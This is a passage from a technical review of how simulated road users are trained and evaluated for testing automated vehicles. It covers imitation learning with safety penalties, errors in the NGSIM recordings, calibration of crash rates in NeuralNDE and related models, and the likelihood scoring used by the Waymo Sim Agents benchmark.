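The paper gives the event rates for the recordings, PS-GAIL and the two versions of RAIL only as bar charts. Its text describes the direction of the differences but not their size:

| Measure | Penalised in training? | RAIL compared with PS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Yes | Lower |
| Off-road driving | Yes | Lower, with a large drop under the smooth penalty |
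| Hard braking | Yes | Lower, with a large drop under the smooth penalty |
| Error in position, lane offset and speed | No | Lower, and lowest with the smooth penalty |
| Lane changes per vehicle | No | Closer to the human average |
| Time gap to the vehicle ahead | No | Closer to the human average |
| Distribution of speeds | No | Closer to the human distribution |

The researchers judge lane changes, time gaps and speeds by how close the learner is to the humans, but for the penalised events they emphasise that the rates fell. A lower rate brings the learner closer to the humans only while it still violates the property more often than they do.

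Suppose humans brake hard in 4% of runs. If a penalty cuts the learner's rate from 10% to 5%, the rate gap shrinks from +6 points to +1. But if the penalty cuts the learner's rate from 3% to 1%, the gap grows from −1 point to −3. In the second case, the penalty may make the learner a gentler driver, but it also makes it a worse stand-in for human traffic.

The 2017 results suggest that hard braking can fall into the second case. Without any penalty, Kuefler and colleagues' best learner matched the human data more closely than behavioural cloning did on lane changes, off-road driving and collisions, but not on hard braking, because it rarely took extreme actions. Penalising its hard braking would have moved it further from the humans. However, it was the only learned driver among replayed cars. With 100 learned drivers on the road, one car's mistakes can force others to brake, so PS-GAIL may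 have started above the human rate of hard braking.

Collision and off-road rates have less room to fall below the human rates, because real drivers seldom collide or leave the road in 20 seconds on a highway. A penalty that reduces these rates will therefore nearly always bring them closer to the human ones.

The paper's theory leads to the same distinction. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions, such as networks that can represent any function, the learner converges to the closest match to human driving among policies that never enter the forbidden states. It therefore cannot reproduce any such states in the human data. They argue that the data normally satisfy the constraint, giving the example that vehicles do not drive off the road. This is convincing for off-road driving but less so for hard braking in congested traffic. A finite penalty does not rule out the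 forbidden states, as the absolute ban in the proof does, but it still discourages the learner from entering them.

Sharing one policy among all cars may also reduce rare events. The paper notes that the shared policy averages over the recorded drivers and does not capture different driving styles. If a few aggressive drivers made most of the hard stops, an average driver might make hardly any, even without a penalty.

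### Whether the rankings agree

RAIL beats PS-GAIL on every measure in the paper. The improvements in lane changes and time gaps are informative because the researchers did not train for them. They may still result partly from the penalties, since a car that no longer swerves towards the road edge probably crosses fewer lane markings. Both measures are also averages. If half the cars follow at a gap of 0.5 seconds and half at 2.5 seconds, the average is the same as if they all kept a gap of 1.5 seconds, but crashes are much more likely.

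The 2017 comparison included more kinds of model, and their ranking depended on the measure. Behavioural cloning predicted positions better than GAIL for about the first two seconds, but GAIL collided and left the road less often over ten-second runs. The simplest model, which ignored its surroundings and drew every action from one fixed distribution, never braked hard. It would have ranked first on hard braking if lower were better, but it had a high collision rate because it only drove straight ahead.

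Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues (2022) show how large such disagreements can be in *Exploring the trade off between human driving imitation and safety*. They tested learners on 128 15-second scenarios recorded at a roundabout. The learners controlled only their speed along a fixed path. In the tests for the first three numerical columns, the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements. In those for the last column, the other vehicles used a rule-based driving program to react to the learner.

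| Method | Position error, 5 s (m) | Position error, 15 s (m) | Runs with a collision, replayed traffic | Runs with a collision, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 7.57 | 13.16 | 86% | 82% |
| GAIL | 2.94 | 4.66 | 40% | 78% |
| GAIL plus collision penalty | 2.17 | 6.11 | 32% | 77% |
| Penalty and progress reward only, no imitation | 3.74 | 8.13 | 17% | 40% |
| MOPPO, trained in both kinds of traffic | 2.25 | 4.65 | 10% | 32% |

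Position error after 15 seconds is a poor guide to how often these learned drivers collide. GAIL and MOPPO have nearly the same error, but GAIL collides four times as often in replayed traffic. MOPPO combines imitation with a collision penalty. It calculates a training update for each and, where the two updates conflict, removes the part of each that works against the other. The learner with no imitation strays much further from the human paths than GAIL does, but collides less than half as often.

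The study gives no collision rate for the human drivers, but people crash in far fewer than a tenth of 15-second drives through a roundabout. All of these learners therefore collide far too often, and a lower collision rate is closer to human driving.

The penalty's effect depends on the traffic around the learner. In replayed traffic, adding the collision penalty and a small reward for making progress to GAIL reduced collisions from 40% to 32%. With 128 scenarios, the difference is about ten runs, which chance could explain. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop in front collisions, which the learner is more likely to have caused and which fell from 30% to 10%. In reactive traffic, the overall collision rate hardly changed (78% and 77%), and front collisions fell only from 27% to 25%. Both learners had trained only among replayed vehicles, so the penalty may have taught the learner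 to avoid collisions in replayed traffic without teaching it much about avoiding them in general.

Replayed traffic can also create collisions that are not the learner's fault, because the other cars do not respond properly when the learner departs from the recorded path. In Kuefler and colleagues' tests, a rule-based controller that should not collide did so about as often as the best learner, even though the replayed cars could brake in an emergency. The researchers suspected that the replay caused these collisions, and they reported hard braking partly because the collision rates were artificially high.

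### When the cameras make the mistakes

The human rates depend on the recordings being accurate, and NGSIM is known for its errors. *The highD Dataset* (2018), which introduced a newer set of highway recordings, warns that raw NGSIM data contain false collisions and physically implausible speeds and accelerations. *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) lists negative gaps between vehicles and sudden jumps forwards, backwards and sideways. A program would count a negative gap as a collision, because one car's recorded position overlaps the next car's, and it could register a sideways jump as a lane change.

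Braking is even more sensitive, because small errors in position become large errors in acceleration. With frames 0.1 seconds apart, a program can estimate acceleration from three successive positions:

$$a_t\approx\frac{x_{t+1}-2x_t+x_{t-1}}{0.1^2}$$

If the middle position is wrong by *e* metres, the acceleration estimate is wrong by 200*e* m/s². Placing a car 1.5 centimetres too far forward in a single frame makes a car travelling at constant speed appear to decelerate at 3 m/s², which is RAIL's threshold for hard braking.

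Researchers therefore smooth the paths before using them. In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues describe using an extended Kalman filter, which corrects measured positions using a simple model of how a car moves. Smoothing removes false spikes but can flatten real hard stops. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) shows that the spread of accelerations in the data depends on how widely the analyst smooths.

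The choice of cleaning method can even determine the human rate of hard braking. *Evaluation of the Gradient Boosting of Regression Trees Method* (2018), which used NGSIM's recordings of another Californian highway, Interstate 80, marked any acceleration or deceleration above 3 m/s² as unrealistic before reconstructing the data. That rule would treat nearly every event that RAIL counts as hard braking as a measurement error, so the human rate would be close to zero regardless of how people drove. Errors also seem to cluster where hard braking is likely. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) compared the Interstate 80 data with the original video and found problems at almost every stop-and-go wave. It also reports that smoothing improves the data only marginally.

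These errors affect collisions and hard braking differently. Real crashes are rare enough that most collisions in 45 minutes of highway recordings are probably false. A learner that matched the recorded collision rate would be reproducing camera errors, so a negative rate gap for collisions is not evidence that the learner is unrealistic. The true human rate of hard braking is presumably above zero, but estimating it from the data requires choosing how much to smooth. Leftover spikes would inflate the human rate, which might partly explain the 2017 finding that the learner braked hard too rarely. Heavier smoothing could change the sign of the gap.

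The errors can also affect training, because the critic's observations include a collision indicator. Each false collision in the recordings is therefore an example of a human apparently driving through another car. RAIL's penalty discourages the policy from imitating these examples. The errors could also affect the tests, since a run that starts from a frame with two overlapping cars begins with a collision that no policy could have avoided.

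### Changes since 2019

Newer recordings, such as highD's footage from a drone hovering over German highways, have reduced some of these problems. False collisions still occur, and they also affect the human data in a public simulation benchmark.

Combining imitation with penalties has become common. In *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues observe that simulated drivers trained by imitation alone often collide or leave the road when humans would not, especially in unusual situations. Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* sorts test scenarios by difficulty instead of reporting only an overall average. In the hardest group, adding rewards based on collisions and off-road driving led to over 38% fewer safety events than imitation alone. This was an improvement because Waymo was training a policy to drive on the road.

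It remains uncertain whether the penalties make simulated humans less realistic in other ways. *Analyzing Closed loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models* (2025) compares supervised, adversarial and reinforcement training for highway traffic, and describes the effect of a collision-avoidance signal on other aspects of realism as unclear. Six years earlier, RAIL's lane-change and time-gap results had suggested that penalties could improve those aspects.

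## Reproducing the real crash rate of a roundabout

The penalty in RAIL lowers the collision rate but has no specific target rate, so it is too crude for traffic meant to test automated vehicles. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) aimed to build simulated drivers that crash as often as real people do, and in the same ways. Their model, NeuralNDE, controls all the simulated traffic at a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor that has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan.

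Roadside sensors at the roundabout record the position and heading of every vehicle 2.5 times a second. *Modeling Naturalistic Driving Environment with High-Resolution Trajectory Data* (Feng, Yan and Liu, 2023), the project's final report to the US Department of Transportation, gives the amounts of data. The training recordings cover seven hours on 2 May 2021 and about 17,000 road users. The real crash rate comes from recordings made between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. on about 75 days from August to mid-November 2021. In that time, vehicles travelled 116,000 km at the roundabout and crashed 14 times, or 1.21 times per 10,000 km.

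### Why imitation alone crashed too often

Fourteen crashes in 75 twelve-hour days is one crash every 64 hours. At that rate, seven hours of recordings contain a tenth of a crash on average, so the learner probably had no crashes to learn from and very few close calls.

It also had almost no room for error. The simulation advances in 0.4-second steps, so 64 hours is about 580,000 steps. A learner that wrongly put two cars in the same place once in every 10,000 steps would have an excellent average prediction error but would crash about 58 times as often as it should. Small errors also accumulate and spread from car to car, as they did in the many-car highway simulations.

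The way the learner picks movements probably makes this worse. For each car, it predicts an average next position and a spread, then draws the actual position from a Gaussian distribution. The prediction takes account of every car's recent path, but the learner draws each car's position independently. Two cars circulating side by side can therefore each move slightly towards the other by chance, where human drivers would have kept apart.

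### Correcting most crashes and letting a few through

NeuralNDE has three parts. The part that learns by imitation is the behaviour network, a transformer, which is the type of network used in language models. It handles each vehicle much as a language model handles a word. It takes the positions and headings of up to 32 vehicles over the last two seconds and predicts the next two seconds for all of them. Its training combines ordinary imitation error with a critic like the one in GAIL.

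The safety network makes a correction when the predicted next positions of two cars overlap. Yan and colleagues trained it to copy a simple physical rule in which cars about to collide repel each other. The push on each car acts only along the direction it is facing, so a correction can brake or accelerate the car but not steer it. Because the rule works for any arrangement of cars, they could generate as many training examples as they liked without recordings of crashes. They drew 240,000 random frames for each of 3,000 training passes and placed a fifth of the vehicles close to others so that the training data included many conflicts. They report that adding the safety network cuts the crash rate by several orders of magnitude.

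If the safety network corrected every predicted crash, the simulated drivers would crash far too rarely. The third part, the conflict critic, prevents this. (It is unrelated to GAIL's critic.) When the predicted next step contains a crash, the conflict critic identifies its type, such as rear-end or sideswipe, and lets it happen with a probability set for that type. The safety network corrects the remaining crashes.

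The researchers set these probabilities in two stages. They begin with one probability *p* for every type of crash, run the simulation, measure its crash rate $c_{sim}$, and update:

$$p_{new}=p_{old}\cdot\frac{c_{real}}{c_{sim}}$$

Suppose that letting through 2% of predicted crashes gave 4.84 crashes per 10,000 km, four times the real rate. The next attempt would let through 0.5%. They repeat this until the simulated rate is close enough to the real one. Then they give each type *j* its own probability:

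$$p_j=p\cdot\frac{\text{share of type } j \text{ among real crashes}}{\text{share of type } j \text{ among simulated crashes}}$$

If rear-end crashes made up 40% of the simulated crashes and 20% of the real ones, their probability would fall by half, to 0.25%, while other types would become more likely and the total would stay the same. This adjustment can only remove some of the crashes that the behaviour network already produces. If the network never produced a head-on crash, the formula would divide by zero, and no choice of probability could produce one.

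### How close the simulated crashes came

Yan and colleagues simulated about 15,000 hours of traffic on 1,000 processor cores. The simulated drivers crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 km, about 3% more often than the real drivers, who crashed 1.21 times.

The simulated crash rate is fairly precise, since 15,000 simulated hours would produce roughly 240 crashes if traffic was as heavy as at the real roundabout. The real rate is much less certain because it is based on only 14 crashes. Its usual 95% interval is about 0.7 to 2.0 crashes per 10,000 km, so a simulated rate of 0.8 or 1.9 would also have been consistent with the real data.

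For crash type and severity, Yan and colleagues had a larger sample, the 520 crashes at the roundabout that police reported between 2016 and 2020. Of these, 498 injured nobody and 22 caused only minor injuries.

The researchers compare real and simulated distributions with the Hellinger distance. If *P(x)* is the real share of category *x* and *Q(x)* is the simulated share, then

$$D_H(P,Q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_x\left(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2}$$

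The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. Of the real crashes, 95.8% caused no injury and 4.2% caused minor injuries. A simulator whose crashes never injured anyone would score 0.15. One that had the right share of minor injuries but also made 1% of crashes fatal would score 0.07, which appears better even though none of the 520 real crashes was fatal. The formula doesn't weight categories by importance, so a low severity score needs to be checked against the share of crashes in each category.

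NeuralNDE's mix of crash types and severities was close to the real one, but severity was measured differently in the two cases. For real crashes, it is the worst injury to anyone involved. For simulated crashes, the researchers calculate how much each car's speed changes on impact and convert that to an injury level, using thresholds from earlier research. In a side impact, a change below 8 mph counts as no injury, 8 to 14 mph as minor, 14 to 24 mph as serious and anything higher as fatal. Different thresholds would give a different mix of injuries from the same simulated crashes.

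Near-misses are far more common than crashes, so they provide more data for the comparison. One measure is the post-encroachment time, the gap between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it. Yan and colleagues divide the roundabout into squares 1.3 metres wide and measure this gap in each square. If a circulating car leaves a square and an entering car reaches it 0.8 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds, and the cars would have crashed if the second had arrived slightly earlier. The other measure is the distribution of distances between vehicles less than 10 metres apart. NeuralNDE reproduced both closely. Cars waiting in a queue are normally less than 10 metres apart, however, so much of the agreement on distance may come from ordinary slow traffic.

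### Which agreement was built in

The crash rate and the mix of crash types agree with the real ones largely because Yan and colleagues adjusted the let-through probabilities until they did. A similar procedure could have given almost any target rate, including a wrong one. The other comparisons are more informative, to varying degrees:

| Measure | Source of the real figures | Relation to the model |
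|---|---|---|
| Crash rate | 14 crashes in 116,000 km | Fitted |
| Crash type | 520 police-reported crashes | Fitted |
| Crash severity | The same 520 crashes | Not fitted |
| Near-miss distance and post-encroachment time | Recorded paths | Not fitted, but the network learned from paths at the same site |
| Speed, distance between vehicles, yielding | Recorded paths | Learned directly by imitation |

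Severity is the only crash measure that the researchers did not fit. It depends partly on crash type, because side and rear-end impacts have different injury thresholds, and partly on the speeds at which the simulated cars collide, which the calibration did not adjust. Severity is still a weak test, because 96% of real crashes injure nobody, and a simulator can come close to that figure by having its crashes happen at low speed, as most roundabout crashes do.

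The near-miss results help test whether the safety network's corrections are realistic. When the network corrects a predicted crash, it produces a close pass shaped more by the repulsion rule than by human driving. If the behaviour network alone crashed at 1,000 times the real rate, the safety network would produce one of these passes about every four minutes. If the passes looked unnatural, the shortest post-encroachment times would probably be too common or too rare. Close agreement among the shortest times is therefore some evidence that the corrections are realistic. Agreement across the whole distribution is weaker evidence, because ordinary driving could account for most of it.

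Agreement on speeds and yielding mainly confirms that the imitation worked, which was worth checking because the conflict critic and safety network might have made it less accurate. Yan and colleagues found that the distance and speed of the circulating car when a driver yielded to it were much closer to real data in NeuralNDE than in SUMO, a standard traffic simulator based on hand-written rules.

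An independent test of the crash rate would keep the let-through probabilities fixed and change something else, such as traffic volume. The training recordings come from a Sunday, so the researchers could simulate weekday rush hours and check whether crashes increase as much as they do at the real roundabout. Yan and colleagues suggest using NeuralNDE to estimate how safe a road layout would be under different traffic flows, and that use depends on passing this kind of test. Moving to another site would be a harder test. They trained a version on recordings from a German roundabout, but only to compare normal driving. They also joined a roundabout to an intersection, but another simulator supplied the "real" traffic, so that experiment doesn't test the model against real crashes.

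None of these comparisons matches individual scenarios. NeuralNDE starts from two seconds of recorded traffic and then simulates up to an hour without following the recording, so each simulated outcome has no human outcome to compare it with, and a match rate can't be calculated.

### A crash rate without crash data

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, object to adjusting the crash rate afterwards. They want a model fitted only to everyday driving to get the rate right, and they think models usually fail at this because they use a bell curve.

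Their network predicts the average and standard deviation of a car's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, using the last 2.4 seconds of its own movement and that of up to eight neighbours. They then divide the difference between the actual and predicted acceleration by the predicted standard deviation. If these scaled errors followed a standard Gaussian, only about six in ten million would be larger than 5. Chen and colleagues instead fit a shifted power law, in which the probability of an error *r* larger than *s* is

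$$P(|r|>s)=\left(1+\frac{s}{a}\right)^{1/k}$$

Here *a* is positive and sets the scale, and *k* is negative and controls how quickly large errors become rare. With *a* fixed at 5, the average fit for human drivers gives *k* ≈ −0.21. The probability of an error larger than 5 is then $2^{-4.76}$, or 3.7%, tens of thousands of times the probability under a Gaussian. In a simulation, drivers therefore occasionally brake or accelerate very abruptly for no reason the network could predict.

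The researchers put both versions into simulated traffic based on highD, a set of German highway recordings. The Gaussian drivers did not crash in 35.3 million miles, whereas real drivers, at about two crashes per million miles, would have crashed about 71 times. The power-law drivers crashed 3.1 times per million miles. Chen and colleagues had not fitted the model to any crash data, so this agreement with the real rate is independent evidence for the model in a way that NeuralNDE's is not, although it is much less exact.

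Chen and colleagues also base the match on few crashes. They report that the power-law drivers' rate of 3.1 crashes per million miles does not differ significantly from the baseline of 2, with a test statistic of 0.88 against a significance threshold of 1.96. By their own formula, that statistic corresponds to only about 1.3 million simulated miles and four crashes, which is compatible with any true rate from about 0.8 to 8 per million miles. If the power-law drivers had kept crashing 3.1 times per million miles over the distance the Gaussian drivers covered, the same test would have given 4.6 and rejected the match. The baseline is also a poor fit for the simulation, because it comes from a US government report and the simulated roads are German highways. The result therefore supports little more than the claim that the simulated crash rate has the right order of magnitude.

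The Gaussian was also a weaker baseline than it should have been. At one of the six highD locations, the reported figures imply that about 7% of the errors in forward acceleration were larger than five predicted standard deviations. No distribution can have more than 4% of its values five or more true standard deviations from the average, so the network's predicted standard deviations must have been too small. A wider Gaussian might have produced at least some crashes. Chen and colleagues compared the power law with two other distributions that allow more extreme errors than the Gaussian, and both underestimated the largest errors by factors of roughly 4 to 27. However, the crash simulations included only the standard Gaussian and the power law.

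NeuralNDE's Gaussian behaviour network crashed too often, and its adjustment, which lets through a fraction of the predicted crashes, can only reduce the total. So their suggestion that NeuralNDE needed the adjustment because Gaussian models underestimate risky behaviour does not fit either. The shape of the random errors is evidently one of several influences on the crash rate. A model that steers cars around a crowded roundabout can cause collisions in many more ways than one that varies their acceleration on a highway.

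### Adding the mistakes that cause crashes

The October 2026 method of Liu and colleagues starts from simulated traffic with too few crashes and has drivers sometimes overlook a neighbouring vehicle. In their May 2025 version, Liu and colleagues explain that the drivers follow standard rules for keeping their distance and changing lanes, which were designed to be crash-free. The dangerous situations come from the added mistakes, which include missing a traffic light, a sign or another vehicle.

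Each type of mistake *i* has a starting probability, and the calibration multiplies it by a factor $I_i$. If $A_{k,i}$ is the contribution of mistake *i* to crashes of type *k*, the predicted frequency of that type is

$$\hat R_k=\sum_i A_{k,i}\,I_i$$

An algorithm picks the factors that minimise the total absolute difference between these predictions and the real frequencies. In an invented example, suppose that over a given distance, overlooking the car in front causes six rear-end crashes and one angle crash, overlooking crossing traffic causes three angle crashes, and real drivers have nine rear-end and four angle crashes. A factor of 1.5 for the first mistake gives the nine rear-end crashes and 1.5 angle crashes. The second mistake then has to account for the remaining 2.5 angle crashes, so its factor is 2.5/3, or about 0.83.

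The formula assumes that doubling a mistake doubles the crashes it causes, which holds only for small changes. Liu and colleagues therefore keep every factor between 0.5 and 2, then rerun the simulation and recalibrate as many times as necessary. Their calibration changes the causes of crashes, whereas NeuralNDE's sets how many crashes of each type to allow, whatever caused them. With Liu and colleagues' method, correcting the rate of one type of crash can therefore change the rate of another, and matching every type exactly may be impossible.

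Liu and colleagues applied the method to a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has six signalled intersections and three roundabouts. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan, and the types and locations of their crashes were close to those in Ann Arbor. All of this agreement is fitted, because the researchers calibrated the simulated drivers' mistakes on the same 2016–2021 Michigan crash data they compare the results with, according to the May 2025 version. They also report traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights, but have no real measurements to check them against.

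The target crash rate is debatable. The Ann Arbor roundabout has about 65 times as many crashes per mile as Michigan as a whole, partly because its rate counts only the short distance driven at the roundabout. A compact layout full of junctions would probably also have a higher rate than the state average, which includes long stretches of open road. In that case, drivers calibrated to the average would be too careful for the layout's streets.

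How much this matters depends on the vehicle being tested. Liu and colleagues used the simulated traffic to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. To save time, they made dangerous encounters more frequent, then corrected their estimate for the extra danger. They estimated about three crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. If the background drivers were twice as careful as real ones, that would hardly change the conclusion that Autoware.Universe is much less safe than a human driver. But the same error could determine whether a vehicle about as safe as a human driver passes the test.

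## Scoring simulated road users by the likelihood of recorded human driving

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes its contest as the first public one for simulated road users. Runs last only eight seconds, unlike NeuralNDE's long simulations, and every scenario comes with a recording of what the humans did next.

A model receives a map and about one second of recorded traffic. It then simulates the next eight seconds for every car, cyclist and pedestrian present at that moment, up to 128 including Waymo's own car. It does this 32 times for each of about 44,500 test scenarios. Entrants never see how the test recordings continue. A model scores well if its 32 runs make the humans' actual behaviour look probable.

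The organisers chose to score models by likelihood rather than by distance from the recorded path because the same starting point can lead to several realistic futures, and a good model should sometimes produce each of them. In their test, one baseline model scored 11% higher with 32 varied runs than with 32 copies of its most likely run.

### From 32 runs to a likelihood

Thirty-two samples are far too few to describe every possible future of a busy junction, so the evaluation reduces each run to a few features, such as speed and collision. For each feature, it makes a histogram of the simulated values and defines the likelihood as the share that fall in the same bin as the human's value.

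For speed, the histogram pools values from all moments of a run, so a model's score doesn't drop if it brakes a second later than the human did. Pooling also lowers the highest possible score. If a driver spends half the run at 5 m/s and half at 10 m/s, even 32 exact copies put only half their values in each bin, and the likelihood is 0.5. Montali and colleagues scored the human recordings as if they were an entry, and the recordings got 0.561 for speed and 0.722 overall.

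Collision has one value per road user and run: either it touched something during the eight seconds or it did not. If it collided in *k* of the 32 runs, the estimated probability of a collision is

$$P(\text{collision})=\frac{k+c}{32+2c}$$

The constant *c* is for smoothing. Without it, a collision that occurred in none of the runs would have a probability of zero, and the evaluation could not take its logarithm. The 2023 paper sets *c* to 0.1, which gives these likelihoods:

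| Runs with a collision | Likelihood if the human did not collide | Likelihood if the human collided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 32 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| 1 of 32 | 0.966 | 0.034 |
| 2 of 32 | 0.935 | 0.065 |
| 8 of 32 | 0.748 | 0.252 |
| 32 of 32 | 0.003 | 0.997 |

The software probably smooths yes/no features less than *c* = 0.1 would, because the human recordings scored 1.000 for both collisions and off-road driving, and *c* = 0.1 would have given 0.997. A smaller *c* mainly affects the top right cell, where it increases the penalty for an unforeseen collision.

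Apart from smoothing, this likelihood is the share of the 32 runs that had the same outcome as the human. The average likelihood over scenarios for a single road user is therefore a match rate. If the human did not collide, the likelihood works as a collision penalty, and each run with a collision lowers it by about 0.03. If the recording contains a collision, each run without one lowers the likelihood.

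### Ten features and changing rules

The overall score, which the challenge calls realism, is a weighted average of the feature likelihoods. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, list the 2025 weights:

| Group | Feature | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration | 0.05 each |
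| Interaction | Collision | 0.25 |
| Interaction | Time to collision | 0.10 |
| Interaction | Distance to nearest object | 0.10 |
| Map | Off-road driving | 0.25 |
| Map | Distance to road edge | 0.05 |
| Map | Running a red light | 0.05 |

(The weight for distance to the nearest object is 1 minus the sum of the other weights, and it is consistent with published scores.) Collisions and off-road driving now make up half of the total weight, up from about 36% in 2023, when each counted twice as much as any of the seven other features.

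Waymo has also changed how it detects violations:

| Rules | Collisions | Off-road driving | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Two road users' boxes overlap at any moment | Road user leaves the driveable area at any moment | None |
| December 2023 | More accurate calculation | More accurate calculation | None |
| March 2024 | Capsules replace boxes | Better detection at overpasses | Smoother speeds and accelerations, new histogram bins |
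| 2025 | No announced change | No announced change | Red-light violations added, time to collision limited to vehicles |

The 2024 changes come from that year's edition of Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, and the 2025 changes come from the current edition. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is not holding a formal contest in 2026 but has kept the leaderboards open, so the 2025 rules are still the latest.

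These rules apply to the human recordings as well as to the simulations. Two cars that pass closely might overlap at the corners if the software treats them as boxes, but not if it treats them as capsules with rounded ends. Changing the rules can therefore change the human violation rate even when the recorded driving stays the same.

It also makes scores from different years hard to compare. The best models now score about 0.79, and the human recordings scored 0.722 in 2023, but this does not mean that the models drive more like humans than the recorded drivers did. *RLFTSim* (2026), which describes one of the leading models, recalculates older models' scores with the 2025 weights. Because it has no red-light results for those models, it gives each a perfect red-light likelihood of 1. If a model's true red-light likelihood were 0.98, its recalculated score would be too high by 0.001.

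### The leading scores

An error of 0.001 is larger than the differences between the leading models. Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026), in *AutoWorld*, report a realism score of 0.7865. Pei and colleagues' model, SMART-R1, scored 0.7858 and was first on the leaderboard when they submitted it. RLFTSim scored 0.7857. The table shows group scores for RLFTSim and three other models, including a baseline in which everyone keeps their last speed and direction:

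| Model | Realism | Motion | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLFTSim | 0.7857 | 0.4927 | 0.8129 | 0.9183 |
| CAT-K | 0.785 | 0.493 | 0.811 | 0.917 |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.6988 | 0.4304 | 0.7114 | 0.8360 |
| Constant velocity | 0.3985 | 0.2253 | 0.4327 | 0.4535 |

The last two rows come from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). The motion scores are less poor than they look, because even the human recordings averaged only 0.49 on the same four features under the 2023 rules. The pooling over time kept that average low.

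The leaders' overall scores barely indicate which of them collides more. A difference of 0.0008 in realism could come from a difference of 0.003 in collision likelihood, or from differences in any of the other nine features. Even the interaction score combines collisions with two measures of distance and timing.

SMART-R1 and RLFTSim also train on the realism score. SMART-R1 first learns by imitation. It then simulates complete scenarios, scores each for realism, and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that scored above 0.77. A final round of imitation brings its behaviour back towards the recordings. The test scenarios are new to the model, so a high test score is still evidence that it predicts human driving well. But if a training recording wrongly shows a car leaving the road, this procedure rewards the model for leaving the road too.

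### When a recording error favours the less safe model

In *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a validation scenario with this kind of error. A human drove normally, but noise in the recorded position made the car appear to hit the edge of the road. They compared three versions of their model on this scenario. The pre-trained version had learned only by imitation. The second was trained further with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, which penalised collisions and off-road driving while keeping the model close to its pre-trained behaviour. The third used search, generating extra runs and keeping the safest.

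| Version | Off-road rate | Off-road likelihood | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 6.7% | 0.771 | 0.700 |
| GRPO | 0.5% | 0.176 | 0.550 |
| Search | 0.5% | 0.176 | 0.548 |

The safer versions left the road less than a tenth as often and scored about 0.15 lower on realism. Off-road likelihood has a weight of 0.25 in that score, and the difference in it accounts for 0.149 of the drop, almost all of it.

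A likelihood of 0.176 may seem high for a model that almost never reproduced the recorded event. The published figures make sense if the scenario had six scored road users and the evaluation averaged the logarithms of their likelihoods, which is the same as multiplying the six and taking the sixth root. Suppose that *c* is 0.001 and that the car with the faulty recording stayed on the road in all 32 safer runs. Its likelihood is then about 0.00003. The other five are close to 1, so the sixth root of the product is about 0.18. For the pre-trained version, the figures fit if that car left the road in eight runs and another car did so in five. Those 13 departures are 6.8% of the 192 simulated drives (six road users in 32 runs), and the likelihood is

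$$\left(\tfrac{8}{32}\times\tfrac{27}{32}\right)^{1/6}\approx 0.77$$

This is a reconstruction, and other combinations might fit. If it is right, the pre-trained model did better partly because it sometimes drove one car off the road for no good reason, and that car happened to be the one with the recording error.

The researchers reviewed the validation set by hand and found such cases in about 6% of scenarios. If each lowered a safe model's score by 0.15, its average would fall by about 0.009, more than ten times the difference between AutoWorld and SMART-R1. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites a much larger estimate, in which a policy that drove exactly like the humans but never collided or left the road would score 0.72, while one that also reproduced the recorded violations would score 0.82. Because the two features make up half the score, a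 loss of 0.10 would require recorded violations in at least a fifth of scenarios. The estimates may differ because the 6% covers only one kind of error, while the larger estimate includes every recorded collision and road departure, real or false.

Over the validation sample as a whole, however, safer driving did not always lower the score:

| Version | Realism | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|
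| Pre-trained | 0.724 | 12.4% | 15.3% |
| REINFORCE | 0.694 | 8.7% | 11.3% |
| A2C | 0.703 | 7.5% | 10.7% |
| GRPO | 0.728 | 9.3% | 12.0% |
| Search | 0.758 | 11.5% | 5.2% |

GRPO and search both scored higher than the pre-trained model, because most recordings contain no violation and the likelihood is then higher for safe runs. REINFORCE and A2C, two other kinds of reinforcement learning, scored lower because their driving had become less realistic. Wang and colleagues found that it was conservative and too uniform, with the 32 runs concentrated on a few outcomes. The run closest to the human path was on average 1.32 metres away for the pre-trained model and more than 2 metres away for these two. In the single scenario, by contrast, the recording error lowered the scores of models that had driven correctly.

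### Matching human collisions or counting them

The organisers want to match the whole distribution of human behaviour, including its mistakes. Montali and colleagues point out that a policy can reach a collision rate of zero by never moving, so the rate alone cannot measure realism. They also object to entries that discard simulated futures containing a collision, comparing this to "trimming the tail of the distribution". Some drivers are distracted, and a badly designed automated vehicle should sometimes crash into the simulated traffic. A simulator that removes every crash also removes those the vehicle under test caused, which makes the vehicle look safer than it is.

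Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, assume that the humans in the dataset almost never collide or leave the road, so they count every simulated violation as an error. They report that the top two entries in 2024 collided in 5 to 6% of scenarios and left the road in 6 to 12%. They worry that if one scenario in ten contains an accidental crash, engineers testing a vehicle have to work out which crashes are informative about the vehicle and which are simulator noise.

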